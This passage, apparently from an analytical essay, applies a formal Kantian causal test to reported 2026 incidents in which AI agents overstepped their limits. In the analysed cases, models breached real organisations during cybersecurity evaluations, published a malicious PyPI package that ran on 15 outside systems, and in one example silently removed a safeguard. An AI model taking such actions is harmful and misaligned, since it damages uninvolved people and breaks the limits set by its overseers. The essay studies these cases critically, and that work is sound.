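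So far we have treated the agents as one. Suppose we instead judge one agent's decision to join, and the other 699 would have broken in without it. Cancelling its action changes nothing, so the action is not a but-for cause of the break-in or anything that followed. Unless K has an entry for the agent's own action, the staff then don't count as means under either reading, and both readings permit the agent to join. The same holds for each of the other agents. A group could therefore do something that the test prohibits, even under Reading 2, while every member passes. To prevent this, we could treat the group as one agent, or count an action as a cause if it is part of an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

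### Fifteen computers

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on the Python index PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems. The people affected were the owners of those systems. The declared goal was to complete the test, and what the package was supposed to contribute is a matter of inference:

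*runs1* := *publish* ∧ *installs1*, and likewise for *runs2* to *runs15*

Each owner has a minus for the package running on their system. If the package was meant only for a target inside the test, the outside systems contributed nothing. Their owners were uninvolved people, so Reading 1 permits publishing the package. Now suppose that any one outside system would have been enough:

*completed* := *runs1* ∨ *runs2* ∨ … ∨ *runs15*

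Reading 1 again permits publication because no single system was necessary. It would have prohibited publication if the package had run on only one system. Before publication, the verdict under this second equation depends on how many installations the agent expected. Reading 2 prohibits publication both times, provided the model includes the owners. An agent that expected the package to stay inside the test would have had no reason to include them.

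If we treat the 700 agents as one and assume that every agent knew it was affecting real people, the verdicts are:

| Who was affected | Reading 1, before | Reading 1, after | Reading 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | impermissible, unless the agent had another route | permissible | impermissible |
| Hugging Face's staff | depends on where their harm is attached | the same, but permissible if the attack taught the agents nothing | impermissible |
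| Owners of the 15 systems | impermissible only if the agent needed an outside system and expected just one | permissible | impermissible |

Reading 2 looks reliable here partly because we wrote the models after the events, when we knew which people to put in P and which harms to put in K. A modeller trying to protect outsiders before the tests began would have had to think of an open-source maintainer, a hosting company and strangers who install Python packages.

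### Has anyone run the test on a working agent?

No one appears to have published results from running the Kantian test on a deployed AI agent. The closest project on Lindner's publication list is IMMANUEL, a prototype robot from 2017 that used HERA to assess dilemmas and explain its decisions. It was built a year before the Kantian test and used HERA's earlier principles. In a later pilot study, Lindner and Hanna Stellmach showed 80 people a video of a robot explaining its decision in a dilemma. Participants who didn't know the dilemma blamed the robot more when it expressed uncertainty. The study did not examine whether a test would have stopped an agent from harming anyone.

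Someone would have to supply the causal model before a formal test could be applied to agents like those in the 2026 incidents. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) observes that language-model agents mostly lack a model of what their actions cause, and that current language models do poorly on formal questions about interventions. In its example, a coding agent changes a database as the user asked but silently removes a safeguard that other services depend on. The paper tests agents that learn a causal model with a separate equation for each variable, using artificial systems whose true structure is known.

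An earlier specification of its model learned an empty causal graph in every run, meaning no variable depended on any other. No action achieves a goal on such a graph, so Reading 1 permits every action. Reading 2 can prohibit an action only if K has an entry for the action itself.
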